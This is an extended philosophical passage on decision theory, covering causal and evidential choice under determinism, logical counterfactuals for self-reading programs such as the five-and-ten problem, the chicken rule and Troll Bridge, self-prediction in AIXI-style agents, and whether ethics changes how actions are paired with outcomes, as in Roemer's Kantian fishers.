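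Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, offers a diagnosis that these causalists could use. Suppose two boxes each contain $100 if a perfect predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take the right one. A friend who can see inside will see no reason to prefer either box, since both contain the same amount, yet it is tempting to take the left one. Gallow thinks the temptation comes from confusing control over what you should believe with control over what is in the boxes.

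A friend who knew whether P was true would likewise see that A1 pays more. But if P is true, the friend would also know that the past and the laws rule out your taking A1. It is odd to defer to advice that you can follow only when following it will cost you $1.

Other defenders of CDT say that the agent in Ahmed's case doesn't have a real decision to make. Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that such an agent can't consistently think that both actions are open to it. Sandgren and Williamson reply that if this were so, nobody who believed in determinism could think they had a choice. James Joyce's more careful version is that someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has a real choice so long as the states they consider are rain and no rain, but wouldn't have one if each state specified that the laws determine a particular act. In Ahmed's bet, the states have to specify this because the payoffs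 depend on it.

Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which this would leave people without advice they plainly need. One of the case's three possible states determines A2, and the other two determine A1.

| | State P (determines A2) | State Q (determines A1) | State R (determines A1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $0 | −$100 | $200 |
| A2 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian is practically certain of R. It seems that Barbara should take A2 and Ian should take A1. But nobody can tell them that they should take these options if neither of them faces a decision.

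Joyce also considers an agent who gives some credence to indeterminism. On Joyce's view, this agent should deliberate as if its choice were not determined, because otherwise it has no choice to make, and it should take A1. Kment tests this reasoning with a bet on determinism, offered to an agent who is highly confident that determinism is true. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and gains $1 if it is false. If the agent considers only the case in which determinism is false, it will bet against determinism to gain $1, even though it is highly confident that this bet will lose $1,000,000.

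Dorr suggests resisting these cases in a different way, by distrusting our judgements about them. Nobody has ever had to bet on the exact state of the early universe, and the situations in which someone might are very strange. That is a fair reason not to reject a whole theory over $3. But the cases require only an agent who believes in determinism and a bookmaker willing to take the bet, not any strange physics.

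Someone who takes A1 and someone who takes A2 can agree about the past, the laws and the terms of the bet, and even that everyone who takes A1 will lose $1. When they imagine acting otherwise, the one who takes A1 holds P fixed, and the one who takes A2 holds fixed the lawful connection between P and the act. Neither can influence P or the connection, and a complete physical model contains both. Under determinism, each has to give up one of these to imagine a different act, and the physics they agree on doesn't determine which.

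## What if the agent can work out its own action?

A person choosing between two boxes may believe that the laws and the past allow only one choice, but they can't tell which one. A computer program that can read its own code is in a harder position. A program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. If the program will take one box, taking both is logically impossible, and the program may be able to prove this before it acts.

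A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if a program gave an output that it doesn't give. The usual readings of "if" don't handle these well. With the "if" of elementary logic, as in the case of the unheated butter, a program that has proved it won't take both boxes can also prove that taking both would bring it a billion dollars, and that taking both would bring it nothing. Conditional probability fails too if the probability of S given A is defined as P(S and A) / P(A), because this ratio is 0 / 0 when the program is certain that it won't do A. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that many people, from Kolmogorov to Alan Hájek, have denied that conditional probabilities must be undefined in such cases, but the probabilities then have to come from something other than this ratio.

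Surgery on a causal graph avoids dividing by zero, but it requires a graph in which the agent's action is already a separate variable. A program given only the world's code, with its own code somewhere inside, has to work out how the payoff depends on its action.

### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* describes it with two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe, U, pays whatever amount the agent, A, takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form

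if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. If it finds none in the time allowed, it takes $10.

This agent takes $5 if it searches for long enough, even though it looks certain to take $10. To see why, let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find.
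2. In P, taking $5 has the higher payoff, so the agent takes $5 when it finds the proof.
3. The universe then pays $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half of P begins with something false, which makes it true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

These steps don't yet show that P has a proof. That requires a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, a formal system contains a proof of "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it also contains a proof of P itself. The five steps rely only on the code of the two programs, so the agent's system contains a proof of their conclusion. By Löb's theorem, it also contains a proof of P. The agent finds that proof and takes $5.

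The logic contains no error. The agent takes $5 because it has proved that if it takes $10, it gets nothing. This conditional is true because the agent takes $5 instead. The conditional "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10" is also true, and much easier to prove. The two don't conflict, because the agent never takes $10. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof that leads the agent to take $5 spurious.

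An agent could instead search through proofs from shortest to longest and use the first one it finds about each action. In this simple universe, it would take $10. But if someone rewrites the universe program to pay the same amounts after a long calculation, the genuine proof gets longer because it has to follow that calculation. The spurious proof hardly changes, so the agent may now find it first.

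Making the agent slightly unsure of its own action doesn't reliably help either. Suppose it almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It now has a well-defined expectation about going right, but that expectation includes the harm a malfunction would cause. The agent may then go left just to avoid that harm, regardless of what is on the right.

Another approach is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it sees what each action leads to. *Embedded Agency* objects that a random act can have different results from the same act done deliberately. Suppose an interviewer for a security job can read an applicant's source code. The interviewer might still hire an applicant that has a tiny chance of stealing at random. That applicant would learn from its random thefts that stealing is profitable, even though an applicant that planned to steal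 would never get the job.

### Slepnev's reduction of "could"

Vladimir Slepnev showed in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that a program can compare actions it can't possibly take and still choose well. His agent is part of a larger program, the world, which returns a payoff. The agent searches for all proofs, up to a fixed length, that "if the agent does a, the payoff is u". It then picks the largest u it found and does the a that goes with it.

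In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent's code twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to calculate the agent's payoff. The agent can prove from the world's code alone that taking one box implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and that taking both implies $1,000, so it takes one box. The "if" part of the statement about taking both boxes is then false, but this does no harm.

Suppose the agent could also prove a different payoff for taking both boxes. Taking both would then imply a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything, including a payoff of a trillion dollars. The agent would take both boxes to get that payoff, so the impossible action would be the actual one. This can't happen if arithmetic is consistent. *Controlling Constant Programs* concludes that each action's consequences look to the agent like a consistent description of a possible world, even though most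 of them aren't.

Slepnev's "could" therefore depends on what the agent can prove. The agent could take both boxes in the sense that it can derive a payoff for doing so without reaching a contradiction. A complete description of the program and its world doesn't rule this out, because the agent doesn't finish working out its own action until it acts.

A reader of Slepnev's post described a case that shows why the conditionals have to be provable and not just true. Suppose the payoff is 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent relies on a module that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The module assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent therefore chooses action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it could have got. Yet both statements are true, the first because the agent never took action 1.

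The same reader pointed out that the argument guarantees only the conditional about the action the agent takes. If the agent proves that action 1 implies receiving 5 and action 2 implies receiving 1,000, it will take action 2 and get 1,000. The argument gives no meaning to the claim that the agent *would have* received 5 from action 1, beyond the fact that the agent proved the conditional.

If the limit on proof length is too low, the agent may miss the genuine proofs. If there is no limit and the agent stops once it has proved a payoff for each action, it may stop at a spurious proof.

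### Acting against the proof

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev describes a method, developed with Nesov, for blocking spurious proofs. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any program ever stops, and the agent uses it to check whether a statement has a proof of any length. The agent follows three steps.

1. If there is a proof that it won't do some action, it does that action immediately.
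2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff that provably follows from doing it.
3. It does the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is known as playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can easily prove that taking $10 brings $10. If it could also prove that taking $10 brings nothing, it could prove that it doesn't take $10. But the chicken rule would then make it take $10, and its formal system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the spurious proof doesn't exist, and the agent takes $10 because that is more than $5.

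The rule works by preventing the agent from proving, in its own formal system, what it will do. The agent's action is still determined, and someone with a stronger system could work it out.

Nobody can build a halting oracle. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, the agent first finds a proof of some payoff for each action. If the longest of these proofs has length L, the agent then searches all proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10^L, for one showing that it won't take some action. Proofs of a spurious payoff and an honest payoff for the same action together imply that the agent won't take it, so the longer search gives the agent a chance to catch the spurious proof before relying on it.

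### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has a problem of its own, which Sam Eisenstat discovered and *Troll Bridge* explains with a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream is worth 0.

In the first version, the agent does whatever it can prove has the highest payoff, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can reason as follows.

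1. Suppose I cross, and suppose there is a proof that crossing brings −10.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing brings something better, since I can prove that the stream brings 0.
3. I would then have proved two different payoffs for something I actually do, so my logic would be inconsistent.
4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and I would get −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10.

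By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof that crossing brings −10, and the agent wades through the stream.

This agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it is unsurprising that it stays off the bridge. But its certainty that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed is strange, because it reasons as if stepping onto a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

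In the second version, the agent weighs probabilities and follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Nearly the same argument as before convinces the agent that crossing will certainly bring the bad result. A sensible agent would allow for a small chance that its reasoning is faulty and cross anyway, but this one would refuse even if the explosion lowered its payoff by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing were still worth 10. *Troll Bridge* also describes an agent that learns from experience, which might cross safely many times, then find the proof one day and never cross again.

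In the comments, a reader finds the agent's reasoning sane. The reader argues that if crossing would mean the agent had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, then the agent had better not cross. The reply compares the agent to a chess player, who has to work out where a move leads without first assuming that only a mad person would play it. Otherwise the player might reject a move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player rejects it. This seems right, and it applies equally to the agent that expects a cosmic ray.

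*Troll Bridge* concludes that agents like these need the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but that the rule lets in a different bad proof. Comparing the lengths of proofs doesn't solve this. One suggestion was that a conditional is spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to prove that its first half is false. Slepnev replied that changing the formal system could make some proofs longer than others, which would change the test's results. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the argument behind Troll Bridge in its original, abstract form, as an objection to using proof length in this way.

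### Two ways to do without logical counterfactuals

Perhaps the mistake is to ask what would happen if a program did something logically impossible. Suppose a robot discovers that its source code is a program, A. It takes action X, then runs A on the same inputs and finds that A outputs X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken Y. We can make sense of that feeling in at least two ways without imagining that A outputs Y.

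The first is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot didn't know what it would do, and its options were the possibilities it hadn't ruled out. It could use ordinary conditionals to choose among them, as Slepnev's agent does. Once it knows that it took X, every conditional about taking Y is trivially true, so the robot can learn nothing from it.

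This fits the way a decision feels, but it makes options depend on how much the agent has worked out. An observer with a faster computer may already know what the robot will do. The two will then disagree about which conditionals are trivial, and the observer can't easily say whether the robot chose well. Spurious proofs are also still possible. The robot probably needs the chicken rule to block them, but that rule raises the Troll Bridge problem.

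The second way is to say that if the robot had taken Y, it would have looked at its source code and found a different program, B. This isn't contradictory, since plenty of programs output Y. A spurious proof would also be irrelevant, because a proof that program A outputs X doesn't show what happens in a world where the robot runs B.

This is similar to holding the laws of physics fixed and letting the past vary. If the robot had run B, its programmers would have written B, and something earlier would have led them to do so. What the robot sees when it inspects its code then depends on what it does afterwards, which reverses the usual order of cause and effect.

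The main difficulty is that "a program that outputs Y" doesn't specify which program. B might be A with an exception for today, or programmers with different aims might have written it in a world with different rewards. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To consider going right, it has to imagine being an agent that goes right despite that experience. The most likely world containing such an agent may be one where this game hardly ever comes up and going right usually pays $100. The agent would then go right, expecting $100, and get $5.

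One reply is that logical counterfactuals are even stranger, because they require the agent to imagine that a program built to find the best option returns the worse one in an obvious case. It is easier to believe that an agent that goes right has a different program. That may be so, and imagining a different program does remove the contradiction, but the agent still needs a rule for selecting which program to imagine, because the payoff it expects from going right depends on the program.

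### A different function or a different agent?

FDT faces the same choice, because its agent has to suppose that a fixed mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use a more ordinary supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this supposition isn't impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume that the agent is certain it follows FDT and stays certain whatever it supposes. Schwarz can't find their reason for assuming this.

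Schwarz has three further worries about supposing something mathematically false. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but they then accept everything that follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT worked like that, supposing that the function outputs "both boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds $1,000,000.

The second worry is that the agent's credences would stop obeying the laws of probability. The agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while making the supposition. But basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so the agent would be certain of two things that contradict each other.

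The third is that a function has outputs for many problems. If the agent supposes a different output for one problem, should it hold the outputs for the others fixed? If it doesn't, it might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks the difficulty is narrower than it looks. "The winning lottery number might have been even" can be true although the winning number is 7, because it means that a different number might have won, not that 7 might have been even. Likewise, "My decision function might have output 'both boxes'" can mean that I might have had a different function. Kocurek argues that FDT gives its usual answers on this reading, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

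The impossible reading matters only for an agent that is certain which function it uses, and would remain certain while supposing a different output. Hardly anyone is in this position, although Kocurek allows for someone who learns their own decision function from brain scans or years of therapy. An artificial agent with access to its source code is more likely to be in it, and Yudkowsky and Soares had such agents in mind. So the difficulty remains for the programs in the five-and-ten problem. The ordinary reading also has a problem, which Kocurek says little about, because an agent that supposes it has a different function still has to decide which one, just as the robot does with its source code.

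For the remaining cases, Kocurek points out that philosophers already have several theories of conditionals whose "if" clause is impossible. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by closeness to ours. Others extend causal models to include mathematical facts. Kocurek prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what words mean. On this view, someone who supposes that a statement and its negation are both true is using "not" in an unusual way. When a theorist describes that person's credences using the ordinary "not", the credences still obey the laws of probability.

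This answers Schwarz's second worry fairly well, but it doesn't determine which unusual meanings an agent should consider. Kocurek accepts that what counts as reasonable depends on the context, and suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which similarity orderings or graphs earn them the most. Such an agent would choose its selection rule by results, and the security guard's random thefts show how that can go wrong.

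### Can you predict your own choice?

Philosophers argued about self-prediction long before anyone wrote programs that search for proofs about themselves. In the 1970s, Wolfgang Spohn argued that someone deciding what to do can't sensibly assign probabilities to their own options. Isaac Levi came to agree, and the idea became known as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

One argument against assigning probabilities to your own options concerns betting. A common way to measure your credence in something is to find the odds at which you would bet on it. But suppose someone offers you a $1 bet that pays $100 if you have tea instead of coffee. You will probably accept and then have tea. This shows that you like money more than coffee, but not how likely you thought you were to have tea before the offer. Spohn and Levi also argued that these probabilities would not help you choose. In *Deliberation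 Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi concludes that it is never permissible to assign probabilities to your own options.

Hájek replied in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), which rebuts the main arguments for the thesis and suggests many uses for credences about one's own options. According to Katia Vavova, Hájek thinks the thesis has absurd consequences and conflicts with mainstream views about both belief and decision. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* finds that much of the dispute is about words. If a credence is defined as a disposition to bet, as in Frank Ramsey's work, then deliberation does crowd out prediction, but Ramsey's model can be trivially extended to allow agents to have credences about their own options while deliberating.

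The dispute matters to anyone who uses these credences in a calculation. EDT usually divides by the probability of the act, but if Levi is right, a deliberating agent has no such probability. CDT also needs this probability when the agent's credence about the opaque box's contents depends on how likely it thinks it is to take one box.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that a prediction and a decision both give you a view of your future, but a prediction rests on evidence of what is likely, while a decision rests on your reasons for acting. In one of its cases, neuroscientists implant a chip that controls your thoughts and tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go. But their announcement isn't a reason to go, and you can make the prediction without having decided anything.

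The agent in the five-and-ten problem treats a proof about what it will do as if it were a proof about what each option is worth. The chicken rule crudely enforces Levi's ban by preventing the agent from working out what it will do before it has compared the payoffs.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that if an agent is free to choose, observers may sometimes be unable to predict its choice, even if they have full information about the agent and its situation and the agent doesn't choose at random. *Embedded Agency* describes a simple way this could happen. If an agent always does the opposite of what a predictor says it will do, no predictor can both tell the agent its forecast and be right.

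### Agents that predict themselves

Recent formal work mostly gives the agent probabilities for its own actions, in line with Hájek's view. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter study a version, joint AIXI, that predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence.

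In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight whenever it predicts what the agent does, so the agent's actions count as evidence about which world it is in. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of EDT. They also prove that, for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never settles on the right answer even in a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this in every deterministic environment. No computer could generate the sequences that cause the failure, and it isn't known whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

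Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The agent's hypotheses can then include worlds containing agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the same device. If the true universe is among its agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions of its own actions and everyone else's converge on the truth. The agent also expects others to resemble it, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions and so get more weight. It therefore cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, as other agents that follow EDT do.

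Probabilities may also help with the trouble Löb's theorem causes. An agent that acts only on proofs struggles to trust a future version of itself that uses the same logic, because it can't prove in general that whatever this logic proves is true. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility, including several updateless ones, would keep their properties over time.

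An agent like joint AIXI also has beliefs about which program it would be running if it acted differently. When it considers an unlikely action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that action, which describe worlds where it is the sort of agent that acts that way. Its starting credences determine which of those worlds get the most weight. But if most of that weight is on worlds where going right pays $100, the agent will still go right and get $5.

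## Do ethical theories only rank outcomes, or do they also shape the pairs?

A commenter in the 2011 thread *Rationality Quotes* said that decision theory supplies pairs of actions and results, and ethics compares them. Some moral philosophers describe ethics in a way that is consistent with this division. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) treats consequentialism as a theory that starts from a list of possibilities that are up to the agent to realise, such as telling the truth, lying or saying nothing, and ranks them from a neutral perspective.

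If ethics and the choice of pairs are fully separate, people should be able to change either one without changing the other.

### The ransom

In the ransom case from the same thread, the pairs change while the ethics stays the same. Suppose the ransom costs you 10 and your friend's life is worth 100 to you. Once kidnapped, your friend always comes home if you pay and always dies if you refuse. Kidnappers can tell whether you would pay. If you would, they always take your friend, and if you would refuse, they take your friend with probability e.

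| | Expected cost before any kidnapping | Cost once kidnappers have your friend |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse | 100 × e | 100 |

Refusing is the better policy when e is below 0.1. If e is 0.02, for example, a policy of refusing loses only 2 on average. But once the kidnappers have your friend, paying is better whatever e is.

Both columns use the same values, with the friend's life worth ten times the ransom. But in the left column you vary your whole policy, as an agent following UDT does, while in the right column you vary only what you do now.

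Someone who refuses to pay kidnappers because refusing is the best policy looks much like someone who refuses because paying is wrong, but they act differently in two cases. If e is 0.3, refusing loses 30 on average, so the person choosing the best policy will pay. They will also pay if kidnappers can't tell payers from refusers, because refusing then protects nobody. The person with the moral rule will refuse in both cases.

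A reader in the thread objected that the benefit of refusing exists only in a counterfactual world. The reader thought that if this counts as consequentialism, so does nearly every morality, including Kant's. Another participant replied that the refusal comes from maximisation with an unusual definition of benefit, not from a set of duties. The ransom case doesn't need an unusual definition, because the friends of people who refuse to pay are safer before any kidnapping takes place.

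People who reject policy-level reasoning can still accept binding oneself in advance. A follower of CDT would commit to refusing all ransoms if e were below 0.1 and kidnappers would find out about the commitment, just as they would commit to taking one box if they could do so before the predictor made its forecast. Schwarz notes that such a commitment turns your later self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision. The theories disagree about what someone should do if they never made the commitment and their friend has now been kidnapped.

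### What if everyone did that?

Immanuel Kant held that you should act only on principles that you could will everyone to follow. His test was whether you could consistently will a world in which everyone did so, which is different from liking its results. People often turn this into a question about results and ask what would happen if everyone did that. Someone who asks this question pairs their action with a world in which everyone acts the same way, so they are using a moral ideal to select which counterfactual to consider.

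In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (Roemer 2019), the economist John Roemer keeps players' ordinary preferences but changes how they optimise. In standard game theory, each player treats the others' actions as fixed when choosing their own. Roemer's Kantian players instead treat the others' actions as part of the choice, and each takes the action they would like everyone to take.

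One of Roemer's examples is a lake where people catch less for each hour of fishing the more everyone fishes. For a small version, suppose there are two fishers who put in efforts x₁ and x₂, and each earns

xᵢ × (12 − x₁ − x₂)

A fisher who varies only their own effort does best by setting it to (12 − the other's effort) / 2. If both reason this way, they settle at an effort of 4, and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. If each varies both efforts together, they maximise x × (12 − 2x), which is highest at x = 3, and each earns 3 × 6 = 18.

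The table shows what one fisher pairs with each level of effort, starting from a situation in which both put in 3.

| This fisher's effort | Earnings if the other stays at 3 | Earnings if the other does the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

A fisher using the middle column raises their effort to 4.5, and a fisher using the right-hand column stays at 3. Both want to earn as much as possible for themselves, so the moral difference between them doesn't come from how they rank outcomes.

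Roemer proves a general result about games like this, in which extra effort by one player always hurts the others. If everyone agrees on the best common level of effort, no other combination of efforts makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. If one did, the person who fishes least in it would do at least as well if the others cut back to the same level. That person would then prefer everyone to fish at this level, which contradicts their agreement that a different common level was best.

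An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against another run of its own program may also vary both moves together. It has a factual reason to do so, since one program produces both moves, whereas the fishers may have nothing in common except the lake.

This is why participants in the 2011 thread objected to Kant's test. Someone deciding whether to lie would compare a world where everyone lies with one where everyone tells the truth, knowing that neither is actual. An agent following CDT or timeless decision theory instead varies its own action or decision, which it doesn't yet know. One participant doubted this contrast because you can also know that one of your ordinary alternatives is false. For example, you can predict that you won't light a stick of dynamite at two o'clock tomorrow. The reply was that one of the ordinary alternatives does come true, but the world that Kant's follower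 selects does not.

In the fishers' case, the objection can be put in terms of earnings. A Kantian fisher puts in 3, which they have paired with earnings of 18. If the other fisher responds by putting in 4.5, the Kantian earns 3 × 4.5 = 13.5, so the pair was wrong as a forecast, even for the action the Kantian took.

Roemer doesn't claim the Kantian question is rational in a game people play only once. People need some reason to trust that others will act the same way, such as experience with their partners or a social convention. But trust isn't enough to produce the Kantian answer. A fisher who is certain the other will put in 3 still puts in 4.5 if they vary only their own effort. To stay at 3, the fisher must also leave the option of changing effort alone out of the comparison, and no belief about the other fisher requires that.

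A defender of the clean division could say that the Kantian fishers simply care about each other. If each wanted to maximise their joint earnings and varied only their own effort, 3 would be the best response to 3. Roemer accepts that this works whenever the players' situations are the same, so the fishers' behaviour alone can't show whether their ethics has changed the ranking or the counterfactual. But he doubts that people who cooperate are trying to maximise the total. And when the players have different preferences, there is no simple way to reproduce the Kantian result by changing what they want.

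Different preferences also make it harder to say what "the same" action is. Suppose one fisher puts in 4 units of effort and the other puts in 2, so that they earn 24 and 12. If doing the same means changing effort by the same proportion, neither wants a change. Raising or lowering both efforts by a quarter, for example, would leave them with 22.5 and 11.25. If it means changing effort by the same amount, they want different changes. The busier fisher would earn 24.5 if both did half a unit less, while the other would earn 12.5 if both did half a unit more.

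Roemer finds that the proportional version gives an efficient result for fishers who keep their own catch. For hunters who divide the catch equally, the efficient version has everyone add or subtract the same amount. A hunter who wants a two-hour nap should ask how they would like it if everyone took one. Roemer offers these more complicated tests as advice to communities and doesn't think people use them naturally.

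The same difficulty arises outside economics. In an example from David Lewis, a telephone call cuts out, and both people want to resume it. If both call back, both get an engaged signal, and if neither does, the call doesn't resume. Asking "what if we both did that?" gives a bad result for calling back and for waiting, but a good one for "call back if you made the original call". So a person who applies Kant's test must first choose how to describe the action, and the description can determine the answer.

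### Putting the rule into the outcome

Some philosophers have tried to absorb moral rules into the ranking of outcomes. They "consequentialise" a moral theory by looking for a ranking in which the acts with the top-ranked outcomes are the ones the theory permits (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Consequentializing*).

James Dreier's method is to take whatever features of an action the theory treats as important and count them as part of the consequences. A duty to keep promises, for example, becomes a preference for histories without broken promises. If keeping a promise would produce 10 units of happiness and breaking it would produce 12, someone who counts only happiness will break it. But someone who also counts a broken promise as a loss of 5 will keep it, because breaking it is then worth only 7.

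A loss of 5 won't reproduce an absolute ban, because a large enough gain in happiness would outweigh it. To reproduce one, Dreier has the agent compare outcomes by their broken promises first and consider other things only to break ties. S. A. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes an absolute ban on lying as an instruction to each agent to assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. But infinite values fit badly with expected utility, because an option with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a lie would have an expected utility of minus infinity, the same as lying on purpose.

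Consequentialising does not seem to change the pairs, although it includes a broken promise in the outcome and a utilitarian would leave it out. Utilitarians tend to include only what an act causes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now standard to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. That covers the act itself, the agent's motive, and any past injustice that the act would put right.

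But this adds nothing for an agent that already pairs each action with a whole history. The history includes the making of the promise and the act that breaks it, even if a physicist wouldn't label them that way. The ethical theory only determines how much the broken promise matters, which is part of ranking. In this respect, consequentialising supports the clean division.

The phrase "everything that would be the case" still relies on a selection rule. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) assumes that for each action there is exactly one possible world that would obtain if the agent performed it. A complete ranking of worlds doesn't determine which world that is.

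Moral philosophers usually take a side on this without arguing for it. Objective consequentialists hold that what you ought to do depends on all the facts, known and unknown. Schwarz observes that they always mean the act that *would* lead to the best outcome, not the act that *will* lead to the best outcome if you choose it. Schwarz's explanation is that "if you choose it, this will happen" depends on what someone knows, while their "ought" isn't supposed to. Given all the facts, including the fact that you won't do something, one can still ask what would happen if you did it, but it arguably makes no sense to ask what will happen if you do.

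So a view about the meaning of "ought" can rule out EDT's way of forming pairs before anyone ranks outcomes. This applies only to someone who accepts that this kind of "ought" exists and is the one to use. A person in front of two boxes doesn't know all the facts and has to choose using credences.

### What won't fit into one ranking

If every moral theory were a form of consequentialism, the word would mean very little. Brown argues that this isn't so. On Brown's definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, with ties allowed, such that in every choice the right options are the ones at the top. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

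- **Agent neutrality.** Which worlds it is right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas.** In every choice, at least one option is right.
- **Dominance.** If one world is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one is never right in any other choice where both are available.

A ban on breaking one's own promises fails the test of agent neutrality. Suppose only Abe breaks a promise in one world, and only Bert does in another. Under this ban, given the choice, Abe should choose the world where Bert breaks a promise, and Bert should choose the world where Abe does. No single ranking of the two worlds fits both choices. Theories that treat rights as side constraints, such as Nozick's, fail this test for the same reason.

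Many consequentialisers respond by giving each person a separate ranking. They say that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he can reasonably prefer two other people breaking their promises to breaking one of his own. A bystander has no reason to share this preference. Brown replies that each person then has a separate good, so there is no single good that everyone ought to maximise.

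Howard disputes this in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that a consequentialist can accept such constraints while keeping value the same for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea as distinguishing outcomes partly by how they appear to the agent. For Abe, "I break a promise" and "Abe breaks a promise" are then different outcomes, even though the same history makes both true. This does change the pairs, because a complete physical model describes what Abe does but doesn't mark anyone in it as "me".

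A theory with several absolute bans can fail the second condition, since a person may face a choice where every option breaks at least one ban. No option is then right, but a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top.

To show how theories fail the dominance condition, Brown invents a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available.

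| World | Well-being | In a choice among A, B and C | In a choice among A, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Right | Right |
| B | 80 | Wrong | Right |
| C | 120 | Right | Not available |
| D | 60 | Not available | Wrong |

When C is available, an option needs at least 96 to be right, so A is right and B is wrong. Without C, the threshold is only 80, so both are right. A single ranking would have to place A above B when C is available and level with B when it isn't.

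One could keep the ranking by describing the outcomes in more detail. Schwarz discusses a similar case, a polite guest who prefers the second-largest slice of cake. The guest takes 80 grams when offered slices of 100, 80 and 60 grams, but takes 60 when offered only 80 and 60. If an outcome is just an amount of cake, the guest prefers 80 grams to 60 and also 60 to 80. The conflict disappears if taking 80 grams when that is the largest slice counts as a different outcome from taking 80 grams when there is a larger one.

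The result of taking the 80-gram slice now depends on which other slices the guest could have taken. This is harmless with cake, because the other slices are physical objects on a plate, but in other cases people may disagree about what the options are, as they did with Professor Procrastinate. If an agent values outcomes partly by what it could have done instead, it must settle what its options are before it can evaluate any outcome.

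Brown objects to making value depend on the alternatives or on the person, because either way there is no longer one good to maximise. Other philosophers define consequentialism more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts as consequentialist a theory with two rankings, which Brown's definition excludes. On this theory, you may give your last aspirin to a stranger even if your own headache is worse, because giving it away is better for everyone except you, although taking it yourself is better overall.

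Brown thinks these failures are good news for consequentialists, because they show that consequentialism has content. If everyone could accept it without changing any of their moral views, it would hardly be worth defending.

### From permitted moves to a ranking

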